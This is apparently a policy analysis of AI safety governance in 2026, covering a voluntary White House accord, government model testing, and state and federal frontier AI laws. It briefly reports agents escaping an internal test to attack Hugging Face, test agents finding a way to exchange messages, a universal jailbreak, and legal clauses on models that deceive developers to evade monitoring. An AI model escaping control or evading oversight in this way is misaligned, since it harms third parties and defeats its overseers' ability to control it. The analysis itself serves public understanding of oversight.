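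Verification is the most promising of these elements and also the least developed. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the signatories left open who qualifies as an independent auditor, which methods the auditor should use, what it must report, and whether the public will see any of it. Business Standard noted that there is also no common auditor or single testing method. One company could therefore give an outside team access to its training records while another pays a consultancy to read its policy documents, and both could claim to have met the third layer.

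The wording of the obligation also varies. The statement that companies "should" put the controls in place is advisory, but the signatories add that they are "committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The second phrase makes the Accord a voluntary commitment, not just a statement of belief.

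The Accord states near its end that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) interprets this as stopping short of support for legislation now. The Accord does not commit its signatories to back a bill, and it names no event, such as a failed audit, that would oblige them to.

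### The arguments over the Accord

Trump told reporters that the Accord was "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported his view that the companies understand they have to "self-police". He has also argued that further regulation would hold the United States back in its competition with China, and that the existing criminal and civil justice system can deal with any wrongdoing. Zuckerberg called the Accord a significant positive step because the leaders of every major American laboratory had committed to several layers of audit and review.

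National Law Review makes a better argument for the approach. Rules that prescribe particular technical safeguards may soon be obsolete, while a duty to have working controls and let an independent party test them can stay the same as the technology changes. The summer's incidents support this argument. A regulator writing detailed rules in 2024 probably would not have foreseen that about 1,200 agents in a test might find a way to exchange messages.

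That argument supports flexible duties, which a legislature could also impose. It does not justify leaving out a penalty or a supervising agency. American banks and listed companies also choose many of their own controls, but they answer to regulators when the controls fail.

The Accord did change the administration's position on outside evaluators. Eastland reports that officials had distrusted the groups best suited to the work because many of their staff have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. Now that the president has signed a call for independent evaluators, a company that lets METR in as an evaluator is less likely to anger the White House. This matters because companies have few other evaluators to choose from.

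Critics focus on the lack of enforcement. National Law Review points out that an evaluator hired and paid by the company is different from one appointed by a public body, and that the public may have to take the companies' word for the results. Senator Mark Warner said the administration had resisted meaningful safeguards without offering a serious alternative, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*.

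The timing suggests a political motive. The signing came five weeks before the midterm elections, and Eastland cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who back stricter rules for AI. If the Accord was a gesture for the election, it may lose its purpose now that the election is over. But Democrats will control the next Congress, so the companies now face a more credible threat of legislation if they neglect the Accord. That threat is probably the Accord's strongest sanction, although Trump could veto a bill.

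### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. His deputies are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Defense Department's head of technology; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

The Force has 120 days to submit a report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The report will cover the risks of AI, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the potential consequences of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if counted from Trump's announcement, or about 12 February if counted from the group's first meeting on 15 October. The White House formally established the group for 120 days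 at that meeting, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Wiles can also extend the group's work or hand it to another agency, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, which cites a copy of the charter obtained by Politico.

For the companies, the most important question in the charter is whether the law should require them to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Such a duty could be precise, for instance by requiring a report within 72 hours. In July, five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI admitted that the models were its own.

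Trump's AI task force has so far taken a softer approach. At its first meeting, it planned "protocols and mechanisms" for companies to give early warning of breaches but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. It also decided to ask the president's council of science advisers to study the technology's risks.

Clayton has said he expects ways of governing AI to develop through dialogue, and has pointed to the risk-management models of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve. Both agencies talk constantly with the firms they supervise, but they also have power from Congress to demand records and impose penalties, which affects how seriously a bank takes those talks. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the Force for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

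Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, lead a working group on carrying out the Accord. They come closest to supervising it, but they can only ask the companies what they have done. Clayton told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The Justice Department has set up a task force whose targets include foreign states, criminal groups and companies that break the law, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Because the Accord is voluntary, failing to hire an auditor is not illegal, so these agencies could act only if a company also did something else, such as falsely claiming in public to have hired one.

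### What the signatories have done since

The Accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, when members of the Force met representatives of all six companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and an independent committee of its board is to review its compliance.

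These dates make the Accord easier to check, but the White House used much stronger wording for the minimum standards than for the board committee. In the statement quoted by Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies "committed" to having the standards in place but only "will aim" to have the committee meet, so a company whose committee met in April could truthfully say it had aimed for January.

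The order of the steps is also awkward. Companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors would use to judge them. The board committees are to review compliance by the day those standards are due, but *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the audits have no completion date and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls must cover. It also reports, crediting Semafor, that the companies will communicate with the Force through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. A single channel is convenient, but it could make it harder for officials to see which company has fallen behind.

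Anthropic had taken the most substantial steps before the December meeting. Six METR employees at the company can examine its practices and incidents and publish their views, which is close to the third layer. Anthropic's board already has a safety and risk committee. The company has also given members of Congress a draft federal bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), that would go well beyond the Accord. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have to review each large developer regularly and report an imminent danger within 72 hours. The department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

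OpenAI linked its November agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to the Accord. These agreements fit the third layer poorly because none of the evaluators is responsible for checking whether OpenAI's controls work as a whole. The broader review of monitoring that OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on would fit much better, once they settle its scope. The fourth layer is easier for OpenAI because its Safety and Security Committee already exists, although the committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation's board, not the company's.

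Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX sent representatives to the December meeting and agreed to the same dates. The choice of auditor will be especially informative in their case. Google, Meta and SpaceX have no outside trust or foundation that could press the board to act on a bad report, so it matters a great deal whether the auditor is allowed to publish one.

The Force's 120 days end within two weeks of the January deadline. Unless Wiles extends its work or moves it elsewhere, nobody in the government will then be specifically assigned to ask what the auditors found.

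### Government testing before release

Governments also learn about models by testing them. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the executive order Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. It created a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before their release, set up a clearinghouse for cybersecurity information, and gave new instructions for defending federal agencies' systems.

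PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) described President Trump's new order as a full circle. President Biden's order of October 2023 had required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day in office and brought back a voluntary version of government review 17 months later. An executive order binds federal officials while it lasts, but any president can cancel it with a signature, as Trump did with Biden's and a successor could do with his.

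The government settled the details with the companies over the following two months. On his blog, Alex Goryachev writes that Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are taking part and that testing can begin up to 30 days before a public release. He adds that the companies obtained protection for their intellectual property and a say in which models are covered by the reviews.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models under separate agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024, when the centre was called the AI Safety Institute, and agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI cites such partnerships as building blocks of a national system.

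This testing has been useful. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two flaws in its ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A company has every reason to welcome help finding flaws that threaten its own customers and are easy to fix. A finding that called for a three-month delay would be a harder test of the arrangement.

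CAISI's leadership has also been unsettled. Transformer reported that in April 2026 the Commerce Department had lined up Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director, but changed its mind while he was joining and chose Chris Fall, a former director of the Department of Energy's Office of Science. Companies may share less with an institute whose direction depends on short-term politics.

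The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has perhaps the best record of publishing its findings. When it tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported that the model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, work that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Its testers also needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round a model's safeguards on almost any request. No law required OpenAI to delay the release until the institute had properly tested the repaired safeguards.

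| | June 2026 order | CAISI agreements | UK AISI arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is public | The order itself, and some details of the framework | That the agreements exist and what they are for | Short memoranda with some companies, and selected test results |
| What the government may see | Covered models, reportedly up to 30 days before release | Major new models before and after release | Models and safeguards that a company chooses to share |
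| Can it block a release? | No | No | No |
| How can a side leave? | A company can decline a review, and a president can revoke the order | Either side can stop cooperating, since no law requires the tests | Either side can stop, since the memoranda are not legally binding |

A company that stopped working with the institutes would still lose free testing by people with access to classified intelligence, and it would have to explain the decision to customers and politicians. Leaving is therefore harder than the table suggests, at least for a company that wants to sell to governments.

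The institutes need the companies' cooperation even more. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in the spring of 2026, it chose to give access to American organisations and the British institute. Transformer reported that central banks and intelligence agencies in other countries worried about being left at a disadvantage. An institute whose access depends on a company's choice has a reason to be tactful about when and how it criticises a model, much like a private evaluator that wants to be invited back.

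Testing before release would also have missed the worst incident of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face. The attack came out of an internal test, and one of the models involved was never meant for release, so a review that begins 30 days before launch would not have covered that model. Governments would need access to models during training, or at least before a company uses them internally with tools and the internet.

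### Procurement contracts and the Pentagon dispute

A government that buys access to a model signs a contract that a court can enforce. The contract may state what the agency can use the model for, how the company must protect the agency's data and how long the service must last. It does not normally limit how the company trains its next model or when it releases one, so the contract should not count as a safety agreement in the Accord's sense.

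Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense shows that a government can contest a company's usage restrictions after signing a contract with it. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The department later insisted on the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions.

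In late February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The label keeps defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the military. Officials had previously used such measures against suppliers with links to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures in March. In a separate case in Washington, appeals judges declined in April to suspend the label but kept the case to decide whether the label was lawful.

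The government struggled to do without Anthropic after blacklisting it. In the same month, Transformer reported that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview despite the label. Amodei met Wiles and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and Trump said a deal with the Defense Department was "possible". In September, Amodei signed the Accord beside Trump.

Anthropic kept a commitment here and lost a large customer as a result, which is better evidence of sincerity than signing a pledge. It could afford the direct loss of $200 million, which is less than 1 per cent of the $35 billion it earned in the year to September 2026. The label was a greater threat because it could also drive away companies that work for the military.

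The dispute should worry anyone who hopes governments will use their buying power to make AI companies safer. The Defense Department used that power to remove restrictions a company had placed on its own product. It could equally have required every supplier to pass an independent audit or to report breaches within a few days. Such conditions would bind any company that accepted them, on penalty of losing the contract. But they would apply only to companies that want government business, and the officials who wrote them could also waive them.

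### Agreements on the pace of development

None of these arrangements limits how fast a company may develop more capable models. The Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. In September, Amodei and Altman both spoke in favour of pacing development, and Anthropic has told investors that it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Nobody has announced an agreement that would meet that condition.

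Even discussing a coordinated slowdown carries a legal risk. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, which thinks the Accord's joint meetings could raise similar concerns. Congress could remove much of this risk by authorising the companies to coordinate under supervision. The president has shown no interest in that. He rejects calls for a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and he does not want China to win.

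A limit that both countries accepted would answer his objection. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November, Axios and Reuters reported. In its own statement, China called the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The two governments announced no limit on training, computing power or the release of models.

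A direct line between the American and Chinese governments for AI incidents is still worth having. If an American company's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's network, the Chinese government might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline for similar reasons in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. They signed their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles nine years later, when each had satellites that could count the other's launch sites. The American and Chinese governments have no equally reliable way to count each other's AI training runs.

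## State laws in the United States and the federal bills that could override them

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the safety of frontier models. Unlike voluntary accords, these laws apply whether or not a company agrees to them. All three require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each developer still decides most of what its framework says, but violating the framework becomes illegal. How long these laws last depends largely on Congress, which can override them and has been considering doing so since 2025.

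### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

The law sorts companies by computing power and revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the first training run. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. That figure includes affiliates' revenue, so xAI has to count SpaceX's. The act's fines apply only to large developers, so a start-up that trained a frontier model would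 have to report serious incidents but would face no fine under the act for failing to do so.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects, including its thresholds for recognising dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased model weights. The framework must also address the risks of using models inside the company, which is where the attack on Hugging Face began. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

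SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators by the day it releases a new frontier model. Developers had already promised to publish system cards, and the law sets a deadline for this information. The law exempts sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, but Google would have struggled to apply that exemption to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it opened to the public as an "experimental" model in 2025 before publishing a system card.

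Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The narrow definition covers theft or alteration of model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke this and only if the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

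The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than the $1 billion in damage that counts as catastrophic, so OpenAI would have had to report it only under the deception clause. That clause might not have applied, because the agents left their test environment but did not necessarily deceive OpenAI to do so. The law needs a better definition if it is unclear whether it covers the best-known loss of control of 2026. Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed federal framework has a clearer one, which would require developers to promptly report any material loss of control over autonomous agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

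The public will learn little from these reports, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in January 2027.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. Unlike investors suing under securities law, California's attorney general does not have to show that anyone lost money.

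Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned $35 billion in the year to September 2026, or about $1 million every 15 minutes. In the invented example at the start, a company saved $300 million by skipping its safety tests. A $1 million fine would not deter that company even if it were certain to be caught. The act does not explain how to count violations, and a court might find several in one episode, but the maximum penalty for even 100 violations would be $100 million. The publicity would probably hurt more than the fine, because the company would have to explain to its customers that a court had found it in breach of its own safety rules.

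### The company still writes the rule

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten subjects, but it does not set a maximum level of risk or require any specific safeguard. A framework that lets senior managers decide case by case whether to delay a dangerous model would probably satisfy the act, and managers who then released the model would have followed their framework.

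The company can also rewrite the framework at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons. It could drop a safeguard on 1 March, release a model on 2 March that the safeguard would have held back, and publish its explanation on 31 March. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter on this point, because it requires Anthropic to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect.

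The legal duty also may not cover a company's most ambitious promises. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep a separate document for complying with the law. Each precise sentence in that document could expose the company to a fine, so a careful lawyer will keep it general.

The duty to comply is still useful. Before 2026, a company could ignore its framework while leaving it on its website. Now, if a company commits in its framework to an outside test before every release and a team skips the test to meet a launch date, the attorney general can sue. Amending the framework afterwards does not undo the breach. The company also cannot abandon its framework altogether, because the law requires one that covers all ten subjects.

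The duty to give reasons also has some force when combined with the ban on false statements. If a company announced that new research had made a safeguard unnecessary, but its internal emails showed that it wanted to catch up with a rival, the attorney general could argue that it had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. Withdrawing a promise is therefore a little harder than it was, and it would be much harder if California required a company to publish a weaker rule several months before using it.

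### New York's RAISE Act

New York substantially weakened its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before it took effect. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. It also required an annual audit by an independent third party, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported. The final version does not require an audit and limits fines to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for later ones.

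Much of the final text, in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, matches California's law, including the thresholds for computing power and revenue. Most of the differences make it stricter. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject. It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, so it cannot wait for a long internal investigation to end. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

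New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to carry out the act, funded by the large developers. The office can write rules and consider further reporting and publication requirements without new legislation. New York will therefore have permanent staff whose job is to read these documents, whereas California gave that job to an office that mainly prepares for earthquakes, fires and floods. The department also has long experience supervising banks and insurers, which are just as reluctant to disclose problems.

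### Illinois and the arrival of compulsory audits

In early July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315. It borrows many of its core duties from California and New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Developers must report critical incidents to the state's emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

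SB 315 goes further than the other two laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act also has rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from trusting companies' own accounts to verifying them.

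The audit should make a hidden breach more likely to come out. It cannot strengthen a vague framework, because the auditor only checks whether the company complied with it. The audit may even encourage companies to write vague frameworks, since a precise one gives the auditor more breaches to find. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law deals with this better. Under it, evaluators would publish a review of the company's latest risk report and state whether they disagree with its overall assessment of the danger, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

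California took a more cautious step towards audits in September 2026, when Newsom signed two bills. SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 creates a "voluntary" framework under the Government Operations Agency, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. An earlier version would have set up a seven-member commission to write safety standards, with seats for industry, academics, workers and the attorney general. Technology trade associations opposed the bill, even though missing one of those standards would not by itself have made anyone liable.

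AB 1405 sets rules for the auditors' conduct. Under the June version described in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, auditors could not audit a company in which they had a financial interest, and they could not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An auditor who broke the rules could lose its place on the registry.

| Law | Main duty | Who checks | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
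| New York RAISE Act | The same, but with 72 hours for incidents, and a disclosure statement | New office in the Department of Financial Services, attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same, with 72 hours for incidents, and an annual independent audit | An auditor that the company hires, the emergency agency and the attorney general | Fines, with a separate maximum for repeat violations | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
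| California SB 813 | None for developers, since assessments are voluntary | Independent verification organisations | None for declining an assessment | 1 January 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | Registered auditors must remain independent of the companies they audit | A state agency | Removal from the registry, referral for enforcement | Signed September 2026 |

California has begun to organise a supply of auditors but doesn't require any AI company to hire one. Illinois requires audits but hasn't organised a supply of auditors. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the California laws were only a first step and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Illinois's first compulsory audits come in 2028. Until then, the companies' voluntary arrangements with METR and others will remain the main source of outside checks.

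### Whether a state can stop a model

None of these laws lets a state official halt training or block a release because a model is dangerous. The RAISE Act comes closest on paper, because it bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. But this is a registration requirement that no company is likely to fail, since the statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and contains nothing about safety. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

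An attorney general might still stop a model indirectly, through other state laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave those laws in force, and in both states the attorney general can ask a court to end unlawful business practices. If a company's framework promised to pause training at a certain threshold and the company kept training, a judge could perhaps order it to pause. But the order could enforce only what the company had written, and the company could amend its framework before the hearing.

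Legislators in both states had passed stricter bills. California's SB 1047 would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, and the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. Governor Newsom vetoed it. The June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act contained a similar ban, which Governor Hochul's amendments removed. Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest models without considering whether anyone was using them in risky settings, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. His first objection is reasonable for many kinds of misuse. It is weaker for misalignment, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test and no customer was using them.

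### Preemption and the first attempts at it

A state law is harder to withdraw than a company's promise, since repeal takes a majority in both chambers and normally the governor's signature. The larger risk is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The US Constitution gives federal law priority, and Congress can state in a statute that it overrides state rules on the same subject. SB 53 includes a clause providing that the act does not apply where federal law preempts it.

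Federal preemption varies in how much room it leaves states to regulate. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so California can require employers to pay more than twice as much. When a federal rule is a ceiling, states can't go further than it does. Congress can also block state rules without replacing them, as it did in 1978 when it barred states from regulating airlines' prices and routes while ending federal control of fares.

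The first attempt to preempt state AI laws resembled the airline case. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without setting a federal safety standard in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on 1 July. Supporters tried and failed to attach another version to the annual defence bill that autumn.

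President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relied on pressure. IAPP reports that it sought to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* warned that New York's law might face federal opposition as a result. Hochul still signed the act later that month, and Illinois passed its stricter law the following summer, though the order may have discouraged legislators in other states.

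Even if Congress doesn't override state AI laws, companies could challenge them in court. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the right to free speech by making social media companies report how they defined and moderated hate speech. An AI company could argue that SB 53 likewise forces it to publish opinions on a controversial subject. That argument would be harder to win than the social media case, because a safety framework mostly describes the company's own procedures and the leading developers published such documents before any law required them.

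### The House bills

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people use and deploy models. A document from Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general could still enforce the standards.

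The draft offered more in return for overriding state laws than the 2025 moratorium had. Large developers would have had to publish frameworks much like California's, with penalties of up to $1 million per day for violations. A company in breach for 90 days would have risked a $90 million penalty. Under California's SB 53, the maximum for the same breach would be $1 million if a court counted it as one violation.

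Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected to that trade-off. He said the bill would turn the "floor" of state laws into a federal "ceiling" that kept states from responding to new harms. His objection is strong because AI changes quickly. Under the draft, a state that wanted new rules on AI development after the attack on Hugging Face would have had to wait until 2029.

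Obernolte also introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) that month, with Trahan as co-author. The bill would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Crowell & Moring counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties in November.

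This power to stop a model covers training and internal use, so it reaches further than a review before release. Its weakness is that it belongs to the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can fire, and Trump has argued against slowing AI down. Anthropic's draft bill would give the decision to a federal judge, who has less reason to fear the president, but the judge could act only if the Commerce Department asked.

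In November, Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to preempt only state AI laws less strict than the federal one, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Her version would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him.

This would make the federal rule a minimum. If it required incident reports within 72 hours, for example, it would override California's 15-day deadline, but a state that required reports within 24 hours could keep its law. Audit rules would be harder to compare. Illinois requires an annual audit by a firm that the company hires. If federal law required an audit every two years by an evaluator that an agency assigned, a court might have to decide which was stricter. A good bill would settle this by letting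 states add duties as long as a company could obey both the state and federal rules.

### The Senate's draft and a blocked vote

Three senators were negotiating a separate bill in September 2026: John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report based on unnamed aides and others close to the talks. Under the bill, the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

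The draft would create a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. This would address the main weakness of the state laws, which is that a company can rewrite its own framework, because a court or regulator would decide whether the company had been careful enough. However, developers would not know exactly what the duty required until judges had decided several cases, and the first case might come only after a serious accident. Combining the duty with published frameworks would work better than either alone, because a company would have to state its precautions precisely and an outsider could judge whether they were good enough.

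On 29 September, the day that Trump and six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord, supporters of a bill for mandatory safety reviews tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent. One senator objected, which blocked the attempt without a vote, so the result shows little about how the full Senate would have voted.

### The companies and the case for one national rule

The leading companies broadly agree that they want a federal standard, but they disagree about how strict it should be and what should happen to state laws until it arrives. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, but said it would prefer a national law. OpenAI had asked California to treat companies as compliant if they met federal or European commitments, and has since published a blueprint for a federal framework. Meta set up a campaign fund in 2025 to support California candidates who favour lighter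 regulation.

Anthropic's position has moved furthest. In 2024 it supported outside testing but wanted governments and companies to experiment before setting the rules. By June 2026, in an essay that the Assembly committee quotes, Amodei was comparing frontier models to aircraft and proposing rules that go much further than any of the state laws. He wanted qualified third parties to test the models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If a model failed, he wanted governments to be able to have its release "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety."

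The AI industry has funded both sides of the dispute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns for a single national framework instead of differing state rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards.

For now, the three state laws are closer to a single national standard than to a patchwork. A company that reports incidents within 72 hours meets all three deadlines, and it can use much of the same framework in each state. Companies with revenue below $500 million escape most of the duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the laws are substantially harmonised and have in effect created a national standard. Levi and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Skadden, look at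 the same three laws and describe the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork. Their description is closer to the industry's most familiar argument, that 50 states could produce 50 different sets of rules.

The argument for overriding state laws with federal law gets stronger as the state laws get stricter. If one state could block a model's release, it might block it for the whole country, because a developer can't easily keep a model out of a single state. Residents of the other 49 states would have had no vote on the decision. Federal agencies also have classified intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers that state officials lack. The power to block a release therefore belongs more naturally with the federal government than with states such as California or New York.

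That is a good reason for Congress to pass a federal law, but not to cancel state laws before it does. It also doesn't show that a federal law must stop states from setting stricter rules. Congress could later copy ideas that states have tried, such as Illinois's compulsory audit. A reasonable compromise would let only the federal government decide whether to halt a model, while states could continue to require reports, audits and protection for employees.

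### What the 2026 midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. AI featured heavily in the campaign. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

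From January 2027 the new Democratic majority in the House can pass a bill such as Trahan's without Republican votes. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. That is plausible for some proposals. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy have already sponsored a bill that would create a right to sue when AI agents hack someone. Such a right would fill a gap in the state laws, since only an attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

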